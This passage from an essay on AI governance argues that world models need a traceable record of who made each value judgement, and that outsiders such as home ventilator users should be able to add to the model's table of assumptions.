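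*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* asks researchers to report what they constrain, who defined the constraint, and whether it suppresses some populations more than others. The same questions make sense for a world model, and better tools would make them easier to answer. ARIA is funding languages for writing world models, with support for version control, which records each change. Such a record could show who replaced one assumption with another, and when, but not the options that nobody wrote down. If an AI system wrote the model, naming it in the last column would not be enough, because that column is for a person or institution that can explain the choice and has the power to change it.

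People outside the modelling team should be able to add rows to the table of value judgements. For example, someone who depends on a ventilator at home may be the first to ask how long a blackout has to last before the model counts anyone as harmed.
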